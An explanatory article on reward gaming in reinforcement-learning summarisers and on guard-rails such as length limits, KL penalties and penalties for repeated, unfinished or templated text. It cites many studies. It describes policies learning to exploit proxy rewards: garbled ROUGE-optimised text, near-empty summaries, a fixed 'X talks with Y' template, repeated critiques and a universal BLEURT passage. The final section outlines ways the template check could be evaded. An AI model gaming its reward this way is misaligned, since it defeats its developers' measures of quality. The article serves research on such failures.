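# Length limits and penalties for degenerate outputs as guard-rails against reward gaming in reinforcement-learning summarisation

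## How a summariser is trained by reinforcement learning, and what it means to game the reward

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to write a short text that keeps the main points of a longer one. Extractive systems copy sentences from the document and join them. Abstractive systems compose new wording, and today they usually run on language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Reinforcement learning is one way to train such a system. The model writes summaries, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write summaries like those that scored well. Nobody has a formula for everything a reader wants from a summary, so developers use a score that only approximates this, and training can raise the score while the summaries get worse. Among the simplest defences are word limits and fixed penalties for text that loops, breaks off or follows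 a template.

### Writing and scoring a summary

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the document and the summary so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, trained a news summariser this way without any human-written summaries to imitate. Their model reads the whole document and a start symbol, then produces one word after another until it reaches a length limit or emits an end token, the special symbol that marks a finished text. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens gives the probability of the whole summary:

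π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the document, y is the summary, and π is the policy, which is the summariser treated as a probability distribution over the texts it can write.

Ordinary supervised training takes a human summary and raises the probability of each of its words in turn. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) identified two problems with relying on this method alone. First, the network predicts each word from the correct preceding words during training but from its own words in use, so its errors accumulate. Second, a document has many acceptable summaries, but supervised training favours the exact wording of one. Reinforcement learning instead lets the policy write its own summary and scores the finished text with a single number, the reward. Any procedure that returns a number can supply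 the reward, so a penalty is easy to add.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the update rule. Training shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of each sampled token, with the shift multiplied by the advantage, which is how much better the summary scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the summary's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

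Suppose a toy policy can write only two summaries of an article, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5. Training samples both. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.2. Their average, 0.4, is the baseline, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. If the policy has one adjustable number per summary and the step size is 1, a single update raises the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.60.

Suppose that A got its score by repeating a phrase full of key words, and that the developer takes 2 points off any summary with a repeated phrase. A's score drops to −1.4 and the baseline to −0.6, so the advantages become −0.8 for A and +0.8 for B. The same update now cuts the probability of A to about 0.17. A penalty affects training only when some of the summaries being compared avoid it. If both summaries had repeated the phrase, both scores and the baseline would have fallen by 2, and the probability of A would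 still have risen to 0.60.

### Where the reward comes from

ROUGE, the oldest of the common rewards, is a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. It needs a reference summary for every training document. Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE directly, but warned that a system can raise such a score without producing more readable or relevant summaries.

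Heuristic scores don't need a reference summary. Laban and colleagues blank out 15 key words wherever they occur in the document and ask a second model to fill the gaps using the summary. Their coverage score is the share of blanks it fills correctly, minus the share it fills correctly without a summary. They subtract the second share because the model can guess many of the words from the surrounding text. With an empty summary it still got 33 per cent of the blanks right, compared with 73 per cent with human summaries from the CNN/Daily Mail news collection. The reward adds five times the coverage score to a fluency score from a language model.

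A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements to predict how good a summary is. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the best of four candidate texts, then trained a network to give the chosen text the highest score. For summarisation they collected up to 60,000 such choices. The trained network can score any number of new summaries without further human judgements, although Ziegler and colleagues got their best summarisation results by collecting new judgements as the policy changed.

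More recent systems often use a general-purpose language model as the judge. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to compress the long working histories of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. They hide about half of the history and have a second model reconstruct the missing blocks from the summary and the remaining context. A judge model then scores each reconstruction on how much of the original it recovered and how much of its content the original supports. This costs less than human labelling and works on any text. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and biases.

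Every one of these is a proxy reward, a computable number that stands in for the quality people actually want.

### Three ways to compute the advantage

The toy example used the average reward as its baseline. Working systems use various baselines, and the choice of baseline affects what a penalty does.

Self-critical training, the method of both Paulus and colleagues and Laban and colleagues, writes two summaries of each document. One comes from random sampling. The other is the greedy summary, which takes the most likely next token at every step. The greedy summary's reward is the baseline, and training minimises

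L = (r(greedy) − r(sampled)) × Σ log π(sampled token).

When the sampled summary scores higher, the bracket is negative, and minimising L raises the probability of the sampled text. Because the bracket compares the two scores, a fixed penalty has its full effect when exactly one of the summaries has the fault. If the policy's most likely output is faulty, a clean sample gains an advantage equal to the full penalty.

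Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues used, replaces the greedy summary with a value network, typically another copy of the language model, that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the difference between the reward received and the network's prediction, so tokens in the same summary can have different advantages. PPO also clips the update. A token stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction relative to the policy that wrote the sample, or fallen by more than that fraction if its advantage is negative. The drawback of PPO is that the value network is another large model to store and train.

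Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples a group of summaries of the same document, eight of them in the work of Zhang and colleagues, and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) applies the same formula to a weighted sum of a topic score and a length score. Every token in a summary receives the same advantage, so a penalty for a repeated phrase applies equally to the words around it. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the advantages in the two-summary example are +1 and −1 both with and without the penalty, which changes only which summary gets which sign. Lambert notes a related bias, in which a small standard deviation magnifies the differences between scores that are nearly equal.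 Some researchers leave out the division for that reason.

### Reward gaming and hackability

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, use "reward gaming" for training that converges to high rewards while the model writes low-quality text with undesirable patterns. They avoid the more common phrase "reward hacking" because it also covers reward tampering, in which a system alters the reward itself, for instance by running code that changes its score. A summariser that only outputs text normally can't do this, but it can write text that the proxy overrates. Usage varies, though, and Wang and colleagues list reward gaming as a synonym or close relative of reward hacking.

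Gaming in this sense is something that happens in a training run. Hackability is a property of two reward functions, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. (The NeurIPS machine-learning conference published the same work as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.) Write J₁(π) for the average reward that policy π earns under the first function and J₂(π) for its average under the second. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

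J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The set contains two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders. If the first function is a reader's real judgement and the second is the proxy, moving from π′ to π raises the proxy score but makes the summaries worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values three clean rooms equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns the robot 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns it 0, though the owner prefers the second outcome by 2 to 1. Because the two rewards rank these outcomes in opposite orders, the pair is hackable. If the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two fixed cleaning plans in opposite orders, so a pair can be unhackable even when the robot's reward ignores the kitchen. But if every policy is allowed, including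 those that act at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant.

The definition is also strict because it requires only that a harmful move exists, whether or not training ever leads to it. In practice, developers need to know which harmful moves training tends to produce, and guard-rails deal with those one at a time.

### What counts as a guard-rail

Laban and colleagues added three checks, which they called "guard rails", after seeing their summariser develop recurring faults. Each check is binary and deducts 2 points from a summary's score if it detects its fault. More generally, a guard-rail is a simple rule, added to the reward or to generation, that limits or penalises one specific fault without measuring how good the summary is.

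This makes a guard-rail different from an improvement to the reward. Pang and colleagues describe one such improvement, in which developers collect human judgements on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward on them, so that bad text that had scored highly now scores lower. Retraining can correct faults nobody had listed in advance, but it requires repeated rounds of annotation. A guard-rail takes only a few lines of code, though it catches only the faults its author anticipated. The distinction is not exact, because a penalty also changes the number that training maximises.

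The KL penalty is a different tool again. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it charges the policy for drifting away from the model it started from. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, training maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)],

where r is the reward model's score, ρ the starting model and β the strength of the charge. With β at 0.1, their setting for news articles, a summary that has become ten times likelier than it was at the start pays about 0.23. One purpose is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something. By Lambert's account most systems trained on human feedback still used such a penalty in 2026, while many set-ups for training reasoning models switch it off. The charge depends on how far the probability has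 moved and is blind to what the text looks like. Pang and colleagues observe that models trained only to imitate human text may themselves give high probability to looping or unreasonably short outputs, and a KL penalty does little to discourage a fault the starting model already had.

Some rules apply only when the trained system generates text. Paulus and colleagues noticed that human summaries almost never repeat a three-word sequence, so at test time they set the probability of any word that would complete such a repetition to zero. This removes the repetition from the output but does not change the policy's underlying tendency to repeat. Ziegler and colleagues used both a generation rule and a training penalty to deal with summaries that had no line break between tokens 55 and 75. Before showing summaries to human judges, they resampled until a break fell in that range and cut the text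 there. During reinforcement learning, they gave any summary without such a break a fixed score of −1, whatever its content.

Guard-rails for summarisers are of two kinds: penalties for degenerate outputs and length limits. The penalties apply to gross faults of form, such as a looping phrase, a sentence cut short, a nearly empty text, or one template used for every document. A careful summary should never trigger them. Length limits affect good summaries as much as bad ones, because every summary has a length and a long one may be long because it includes useful detail.

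A developer can enforce a length limit by cutting the text off or by lowering the reward. Cutting the text off guarantees the limit and, in the terms of Skalse and colleagues, shrinks the set of policies instead of changing the proxy. However, Laban and colleagues found that summaries which reached the limit without an end token often stopped mid-sentence, and one of their three penalties discourages this. Lowering the reward lets the policy keep writing but penalises the extra length. Zhang and colleagues subtract λ|S|/L from their quality score, where |S| is the summary's length, L is the maximum budget and λ is a weight the developer chooses. Each additional token lowers the reward by λ/L, so training still favours a longer summary when the extra text raises the quality score by more than the added penalty.

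## What summary rewards fail to penalise

Zhang and colleagues subtract a length term from their reward because nothing else in it discourages long summaries. Most guard-rails similarly make up for something the reward does not measure. A proxy reward depends on a few measurable features of a summary, so two summaries that match on those features get the same score however different they look to a reader. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call such a group of outputs an equivalence class. Because the reward does not separate the good members of the class from the bad, training tends to favour whichever are easiest to produce. A developer who knows what a reward measures can therefore often guess which fault will appear.

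| What the reward measures | Faults that cost nothing | Guard-rail that addresses them |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the document's content the summary carries | Excess length, repetition | Word budget, length penalty, repetition penalty |
| Word overlap with a human summary | Broken grammar, cut-off sentences | Penalty for unfinished text |
| Whether the document supports the summary | Omission, near-emptiness, copying | Minimum length, KL penalty |
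| A neural network's estimate of human judgement | Any fault that was rare in its training data | A penalty for each fault that turns up |

### Rewards for included content

Zhang and colleagues score a summary by how well a second model can rebuild the agent's history from it, so a longer summary does not score lower just for its length. A summary that copied the whole history would allow a nearly perfect reconstruction, and they warn that this score alone may favour overly long summaries.

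Even with the length term in place, training seems to have made the summaries somewhat longer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, the untrained version of the same model shortened the history by 77 per cent and the trained version by 69 per cent. The agent that relied on the trained version also solved more tasks, 59 per cent against 51, so the extra text was probably useful. However, a reconstruction score counts trivial details along with important ones and sets no point at which a summary should end. The coverage score that Laban and colleagues used also favours longer summaries, because they have room for more of the blanked-out words.

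A clear recent case of gaming by volume comes from a model that writes critiques rather than summaries. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare two answers to the same question, critique both and pick the better one. Part of the reward measured how closely the model's critiques matched a human reviewer's. The first version used recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. If the human made four points, a model that makes forty is more likely to match all four than a model that makes five. The model learned to write an excessive number of critiques, which raised its training reward while its benchmark results fell.

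The team had labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and compared several automatic scores with the labels. Recall over all the human's points, computed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best, agreeing with the labels 94 per cent of the time. F1, which averages recall with precision (the share of the model's points that match one of the human's), agreed 86 per cent of the time. But the test covered only existing critiques, so it could not show what a model would write once the score became its reward.

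The team settled on F1, under which a critique that matches nothing lowers the score. In long training runs, the model also gamed this reward by repeating identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, and it picked the better answer less often. Presumably each copy of a good point still counted as a match, so repetition did not lower precision. To fix this, the team told the judge to check first whether the model had repeated an argument, in effect building a repetition guard-rail into the reward.

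*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports the same problem in another system that does not summarise, a model that names emotions in its own words. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, so it did not penalise near-duplicates, and every further word was another chance to match the human labels. As a result, the outputs filled up with emotion words. The developers then scaled down the reward for lists longer than the human one. Under one of their three formulas, a list twice as long earns half the reward.

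### Rewards for word overlap

ROUGE also rewards content, but it doesn't measure whether the words a summary shares with the human-written one form sentences. In 2017, Paulus and colleagues compared a summariser trained only to imitate human summaries with one trained by reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, the imitation model scored 35.5 on ROUGE-L and the ROUGE-trained model scored 39.1. But human raters, who marked summaries of 100 articles on a ten-point scale, gave the ROUGE-trained model lower scores for both readability (4.2 against 6.8) and relevance (6.3 against 7.1).

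The ROUGE-trained model's summary of a motor-racing story begins sensibly, then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, the single-word version of the metric, while the imitation model's more readable summary scored 42. Fragments like these can contain words from the reference, and ROUGE-1 does not penalise unfinished sentences. Short, truncated sentences towards the end were the most common readability problem in the ROUGE-trained model's output. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences, as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

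They solved this by training on the reward and the human summaries together. The resulting model scored 7.0 for readability, slightly above imitation alone, but its ROUGE-L fell to 36.9, losing about three fifths of the gain from training on the reward alone.

Two years later, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) found the same damage in a different architecture. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, they added a ROUGE-L reward to an existing summariser. ROUGE-L rose from 37.4 to 41.6, but readability, rated by three English speakers on 50 articles, fell from 7.1 to 2.1. The summaries often started reasonably and then turned into meaningless text. Relevance fell only from 5.8 to 5.5, which fits a reward that measures content but not form.

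Scialom and colleagues also went back to the summaries that Paulus and colleagues had asked people to rate. The rank correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings was only 0.13 for readability and 0.18 for relevance, so the metric was a weak guide to quality even before any further optimisation against it. They then combined ROUGE-L with two scores from a question-answering model, which had to answer questions about the article using the summary. This reward kept readability at 7.0 and raised relevance to 6.2. The question-answering model had been trained on ordinary prose, so a summary had to be at least partly readable for it to find the answers. Weighting the three scores equally gave ROUGE-L a larger share of the total, and readability fell to 5.9.

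### Rewards for faithfulness

A faithfulness reward measures whether the document supports what the summary states. Each added claim risks an error and may not raise the reward, so the safest summary is very short or copied from the source. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the same incentive for a model that answers questions. An answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and is far easier to produce.

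Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, expected this problem and designed their training around it. Their reward came from an entailment classifier, a network that estimates whether one text follows from another. They predicted that on its own it could produce summaries that copied heavily or contained little information. So they started from a competent supervised summariser and added a KL penalty to keep the policy near it. Summed over a whole summary, the reward was

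R(x, y) = (1 − α) log P(x entails y) + α log [ρ(y | x) / π(y | x)],

where P is the classifier's probability, ρ the supervised model, π the policy and α the weight of the KL penalty. They trained a model with 11 billion parameters on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest.

| Model | Supported, by classifier | Supported, by human raters | Salient, by human raters | Mean length in tokens | Summary words also in the article |
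|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 64% | 27% | 62% | 21.7 | 69% |
| Stronger KL penalty (α = 0.2) | 83% | 39% | 71% | 20.1 | 72% |
| Weaker KL penalty (α = 0.1) | 95% | 57% | 78% | 17.7 | 75% |

The two reinforcement-learning runs also differed in how randomly they sampled words, so the KL penalty does not account for the whole gap between them. The summaries did not collapse in either run. They became 7 per cent shorter in one and 18 per cent shorter in the other, and a measure of the typical length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to between 0.9 and 1. Raters preferred the shortest summaries on every criterion except comprehensibility, where the differences were small. The human-written summaries in XSum help to explain this. They are the opening sentences of news stories, which often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat, and raters found only 24 per cent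 of them fully supported. A model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details, so dropping details was often an improvement.

Training also removed some real information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the policy had left something out, and in 13 it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one. It changed "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts, and dropped "on suspicion of manslaughter" from a report of two arrests. With a smaller KL penalty, the summaries were even shorter.

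The protection also depended on model size. With the stronger KL penalty, versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed their average length only slightly, but a version with 220 million parameters degenerated and wrote summaries about half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger supervised model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the KL penalty penalises them more. If the starting model gives a near-empty summary almost the same probability as a good one, the penalty does little to discourage it, and a minimum length is the more dependable guard-rail.

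The table also shows that the reward classifier accepted 95 per cent of the summaries from the run with the weaker KL penalty, while human raters accepted 57 per cent. Of 39 summaries the raters rejected, 28 had a small invented or unsupported detail, such as a job title the article never mentioned, and the classifier had passed most of these. A length rule would not catch such details, because they can appear in sentences of ordinary length.

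A faithfulness reward doesn't always make text shorter, either. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned their question-answering model on whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest factual precision. The average number of correct facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. But when they used precision alone as a reinforcement-learning reward, correct facts rose to 30.0. A judge preferred these answers to the original model's only 43.5 per cent of the time, because some of the facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and a long series of correct statements about immigration law.

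The precision formula may explain why the answers did not shrink. To avoid dividing by zero, Chen and colleagues computed precision as F / (T + 1), where F is the number of correct claims and T the total. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with fifty scores 0.98, so the formula unintentionally penalises very short answers. Adding a reward for the number of correct facts raised that number to 38.3 but lowered the preference rate to 36.9 per cent. Only a separate reward for relevance raised the preference rate above half. A summariser could similarly fill its space with safe, marginal details from the document, and a minimum length would not prevent this.

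### Reward models on unfamiliar text

In 2022, Pang and colleagues used a faithfulness classifier as the reward for AgreeSum, a task in which the system reads a group of articles and writes a summary that every one of them supports. The classifier matched human labels on 79 per cent of held-out examples, and the shortest summary in its data had 7 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the policy's output collapsed, and more than 90 per cent of its summaries had 2 tokens or fewer.

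Pang and colleagues concede that a near-empty summary may technically follow from the articles, so part of the cause was the usual tendency of faithfulness rewards to favour brevity. But the classifier's training data also contained no examples of that length. The two-token summary was therefore out of support, and its score was a by-product of fitting the classifier to longer texts. A rule rejecting summaries under 7 tokens would have kept the policy within the range of lengths in the training data.

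The problem is a case of covariate shift, where the texts a reward model has to score come to differ from those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning causes this shift because each update changes what the policy writes. Pang and colleagues found another instance in machine translation. They trained a German-to-English model using a compact version of BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, as the reward. The average BLEURT score on test sentences rose from 63.9 to 65.5, so the training succeeded by that measure.

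They then looked at source sentences longer than 180 tokens. BLEURT's training data contained hardly any translations of that length and hardly any repetitive ones. Among 247,157 rated translations, only 58 had repeats making up more than 40 per cent of their three-token sequences. In the first 45,000 steps of reinforcement learning, translations of the long sentences averaged 42.7 on BLEURT when they had that much repetition and 42.3 when they had less than 20 per cent, so the reward in effect did not penalise looping text. As training continued, the score and the amount of repetition rose together, and increasing the weight of the KL penalty did not remove the problem.

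BLEURT could fail more drastically. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English-to-German model with a related method, which generates several candidate translations and shifts probability towards those that score well. When its BLEURT score peaked, the model had largely stopped translating. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it produced one garbled passage about a hotel's good location and helpful staff 689 times, and a nearly identical passage 386 times. The passage scored 0.87 out of about 1 even when the reference translation was "123". Average BLEURT had risen by 15 per cent, while BLEU, a metric based on word overlap, had fallen to zero.

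The hotel passage can be traced to the training data of both the model and the metric. The translation data included many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to generate, and BLEURT's own training data came partly from similar material. A German-to-English model trained on another metric, BARTScore, wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and Yan and colleagues suspect that such a metric overrates text that is easy to generate. Training was stable with three other neural metrics, and BLEURT itself caused no collapse in translation into English. In summarisers, penalties for templates and repetition target the same kinds of output, where a model gives the same passage for every source or keeps repeating a word.

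### Accurate reward models with small errors

Pang and colleagues identify three causes of reward gaming: unfamiliar text, labelling noise, in which annotators make the same mistake on a whole group of examples, and natural spurious correlation, in which a harmless feature happens to accompany good ratings. They studied all three under controlled conditions using Sudoku, where a program can check the true answer. The policy received the first part of a valid grid and had to fill in the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of whether the completed grid was valid.

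| Cause | Flaw in the classifier's training data | Classifier's test accuracy | Valid grids from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling noise | 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, carry the label "valid" | 99.3% | Under 15% |
| Natural spurious correlation | Almost every invalid grid repeats a number in its last nine cells | 99.9% | About 7% early in training |
| Covariate shift | Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% |

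The noise experiment shows most clearly how a reward with 99.3 per cent accuracy can ruin a policy. Only the 500 invalid grids mislabelled as valid, 0.05 per cent of the million examples, ended in 7, so the classifier learned that a final 7 means a valid grid. When Pang and colleagues gave it 1,000 invalid full-length grids ending in 7, it labelled all of them valid. This mistake barely affected test accuracy because such grids were as rare in the test data as in the training data. But nothing limited how many the policy could generate. About 85 per cent of its grids soon ended in 7, and its average reward rose above 0.8. By comparison, 74.7 per cent of the grids were valid when a model was trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones.

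In the spurious-correlation experiment, the classifier's data had no mislabelled examples. Checking the last nine cells for repeats was enough to separate nearly all the good grids in that data from the bad ones. The policy learned to avoid repeats in those cells, but 93 per cent of the grids that had no repeats there were still wrong. The covariate-shift classifier passed 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number.

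Spurious correlations also appeared in real data. For Chinese-to-English translation, Pang and colleagues trained a reward on expert annotations that marked the erroneous words in each translation. The experts had marked 98.3 per cent of the ellipses as error-free. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The imitation-trained model scored 23.1 on BLEU, and none of the reinforcement-learning runs exceeded 21.0, although all of them included a KL penalty.

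When the researchers trained the reward and the translator again, the translator overused different words. In one run it overused "conduct", which made up 0.01 per cent of the words in the annotated data and was error-free about 95 per cent of the time. One output from that run stated that countries had "been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. In another run, the translator began to overuse "in accordance with".

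Pang and colleagues used small, specialised models to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. The critique-writing model of 2026 is evidence that newer systems have the problem too. The change in favoured words is the most awkward result for anyone designing guard-rails, because a penalty on ellipses would have been easy to write but would have done nothing about "conduct". Pang and colleagues expect that suppressing particular words would push the policy towards other words, or towards features that people find harder to recognise.

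## Penalties for repeated, unfinished and formulaic summaries

The Summary Loop, a news summariser that Laban and colleagues built on the early language model GPT-2, has guard-rails that penalise patterns rather than specific words. They apply when a summary repeats a three-word sequence, lacks an end token, or uses a word that keeps appearing in the same position from one summary to the next.

### The reward in the Summary Loop

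Most of the reward comes from the coverage score, which depends on how well a summary helps another model fill in 15 key words blanked out of the article. A program picks the words by tf-idf, which is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare in others. Laban and colleagues also tried 10, 12 and 20 words, which made little difference to the summarisers.

The model that fills in the blanks is a version of BERT, a network originally trained largely to fill in blanks. The team had ruled out human summaries, so they adapted the network using the first 50 words of each article in their place. They then froze it, because a scoring model that kept learning alongside the summariser might have helped the summariser game the reward.

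The score subtracts the share of blanks that the model can fill without a summary. If "Chile" is still visible near the word "capital", "Santiago" is an easy guess. Given a human-written headline, the model fills 48 per cent of the blanks, but after the subtraction the headline scores only 0.14. Human summaries from CNN/Daily Mail average 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the first 46 words of an article, which are about the same length. The score therefore gives credit for reworded content.

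Coverage alone gives the policy no reason to write sentences, because the blanks are never articles, pronouns or punctuation marks. A second GPT-2 model, tuned on news, therefore scores the wording:

fluency(S) = 1 − [ℓ(S) − ℓ_low] / [ℓ_high − ℓ_low].

Here ℓ(S) is the summary's log-perplexity, which is low when each word is easy to predict from the words before it. The constants ℓ_low and ℓ_high keep the score mostly between 0 and 1. Among real headlines, "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" scores 0.75, while "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap" scores 0.16. A journalist wrote both, so the score evidently measures how ordinary the wording is. A model can therefore easily raise its fluency score by using stock phrases.

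Laban and colleagues trained separate models with budgets of 10, 24 and 46 words, matching the typical lengths of headlines and of summaries in the Newsroom and CNN/Daily Mail news collections. Given an article about Chile's decision not to host two international summits, the 10-word model wrote "Pinera cancelled the APEC summit at Santiago", with a coverage score of 0.22. The 24-word model produced the phrase "Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit" and scored 0.33. Its English is worse, but the reward gives coverage a weight of 5 and fluency a weight of 1, so the extra key words added 0.55 points.

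### The three guard-rails

Each guard-rail takes 2 points off a summary that shows its fault. The repetition rule applies if any sequence of three words occurs more than once, which seldom happens in the summaries that people write. The unfinished-sentence rule applies if the policy reaches its word limit without emitting an end token. (Summarisers trained on human preferences use similar fixed scores for a missing line break or end token.)

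The template rule was added because one model began, during training, to write every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling the three slots with names and key words from the article. Those words filled a few blanks, so the summary always earned a small positive coverage score. The summary was often false, because the article didn't describe X talking with Y.

To detect this, the training program keeps the last 100 summaries and counts how often each word occurs at each position. If any word fills the same position in more than half of them, the penalty applies. Here "talks" was the second word of most summaries and "about" was the fifth. Unusually, a summary's reward depends on what the policy wrote about other articles, so a sentence that would be fine on its own loses 2 points if the policy has used its pattern too often.

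The size of the deduction is easiest to see in an example. Suppose the policy samples a summary with a coverage score of 0.42 and a fluency score of 0.60, for a total of 2.7. The greedy summary of the same article has 0.39 and 0.65, for a total of 2.6. In self-critical training the loss is then

L = (2.6 − 2.7) × Σ log π = −0.1 × Σ log π,

and minimising it makes the sampled summary more likely. Now suppose the sampled summary used a phrase twice. Its score drops to 0.7 and the bracket becomes +1.9. Minimising the loss now makes the same summary less likely, and the push is 19 times as strong as before. To earn back 2 points, a summary would have to fill another 40 per cent of the blanks, slightly more than an average human summary from CNN/Daily Mail adds in total.

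### What the trained models wrote

In the finished models, 2 per cent of summaries triggered the repetition rule, 5 per cent lacked an end token and 2.5 per cent triggered the template rule. Laban and colleagues call the guard-rails simple and effective, but they report no run without them and do not say how often an unpenalised model shows each fault. The separate effect of the rules is therefore unknown, and some of the faults might have faded with further training anyway.

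The 2 per cent figure is also surprising given that three of the six annotated summaries in the paper's appendix repeat a three-word sequence. Those six are illustrations rather than a random sample, and the policy may have generated them differently from the summaries used to calculate the percentages, but they are a reason to treat the trigger rates as approximate.

On CNN/Daily Mail, the model with the longest budget scored 37.7 on ROUGE-1. TextRank, an older extractive method that also needs no human summaries, scored 35.2, and Bottom-Up, a system trained on human summaries, scored 41.2. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored 40.3. On Newsroom, the 24-word model scored 27.0, against 24.5 for TextRank and 32.0 for the first three sentences. These were respectable results for a system trained without human summaries, though the models were small even for the time.

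The first author also checked 200 summaries from each of three systems by hand, without knowing which system had written which. Of the Summary Loop's summaries, 24 per cent contradicted the article and 18 per cent had at least one badly formed sentence. Bottom-Up's summaries contradicted the article more often (31 per cent) but had badly formed sentences slightly less often (15 per cent). A pointer-generator, a supervised network that can copy words directly from the article, did better on both measures (11 and 7 per cent), but it had less room for error because it copied longer passages. These averaged 25 words, compared with 8 for the Summary Loop and 4 for human writers.

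None of the guard-rails tests for factual or grammatical errors. One summary reported that British couples were "opting for religious ceremonies" when the article said such weddings were falling out of favour. Another, about a singer's daughter in a coma, ended with "She is the same condition." The reward did not help identify such mistakes. Based on the average coverage and fluency scores on CNN/Daily Mail, the model's summaries earned 2.65 points and the human ones 2.57.

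### Hard cases for the three rules

One published summary opens by saying that the British politician Ed Miliband has hired an American guru who "can help politicians on their leadership skills", and its next sentence repeats this in almost the same words. The repetition rule correctly fires because both sentences contain "Miliband has hired", "can help politicians" and "their leadership skills". It would not fire if the second sentence said instead that the Labour leader had recruited a firm to make politicians better at leading. That sentence would be equally redundant, but it would have no three-word phrase in common with the first.

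The rule can also penalise harmless repetition. A summary about a gadget called the Oak Bottle contains "Oak Bottle promises" in two sentences that report different promises. An editor might vary the phrasing, but the repetition hardly deserves a 2-point deduction. Three-word names are a worse problem, because a summary that mentions the Bank of England twice by its full name gets the same deduction as one that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. The policy can avoid the penalty by using a pronoun or a shorter name, which is often good style but sometimes makes it unclear who is meant. Requiring a match of four or five words would exempt most names but miss more near-repeats.

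An end token indicates that the policy ended the summary itself, but not that it finished the last sentence. One of the published summaries, about a villa on Lake Garda, ends with the fragment "For about 18 million Euros." On the 24-word model's page at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, three of four sample summaries break off in mid-sentence, one of them after "Yes, and". The sample code prints only the text before the end marker, which suggests that the model had emitted the marker at those points and would have avoided the penalty. However, the code loads the 46-word model, so it may not have produced these samples. Conversely, a summary that completes its last sentence on the final permitted word loses 2 points because it has no room for an end token.

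The template rule depends on exact word positions. Suppose all of the last 100 summaries follow the "X talks with Y" pattern, but X is a single name in 45 of them, a full name in another 45 and a longer title in the rest. Then "talks" is the second word 45 times and the third word 45 times, so it stays below the 50 per cent threshold at both positions. Putting "Today" in front of half the summaries would have a similar effect, as would rotating between three templates. A check for word sequences shared across many summaries, wherever they occur, would be harder to evade.

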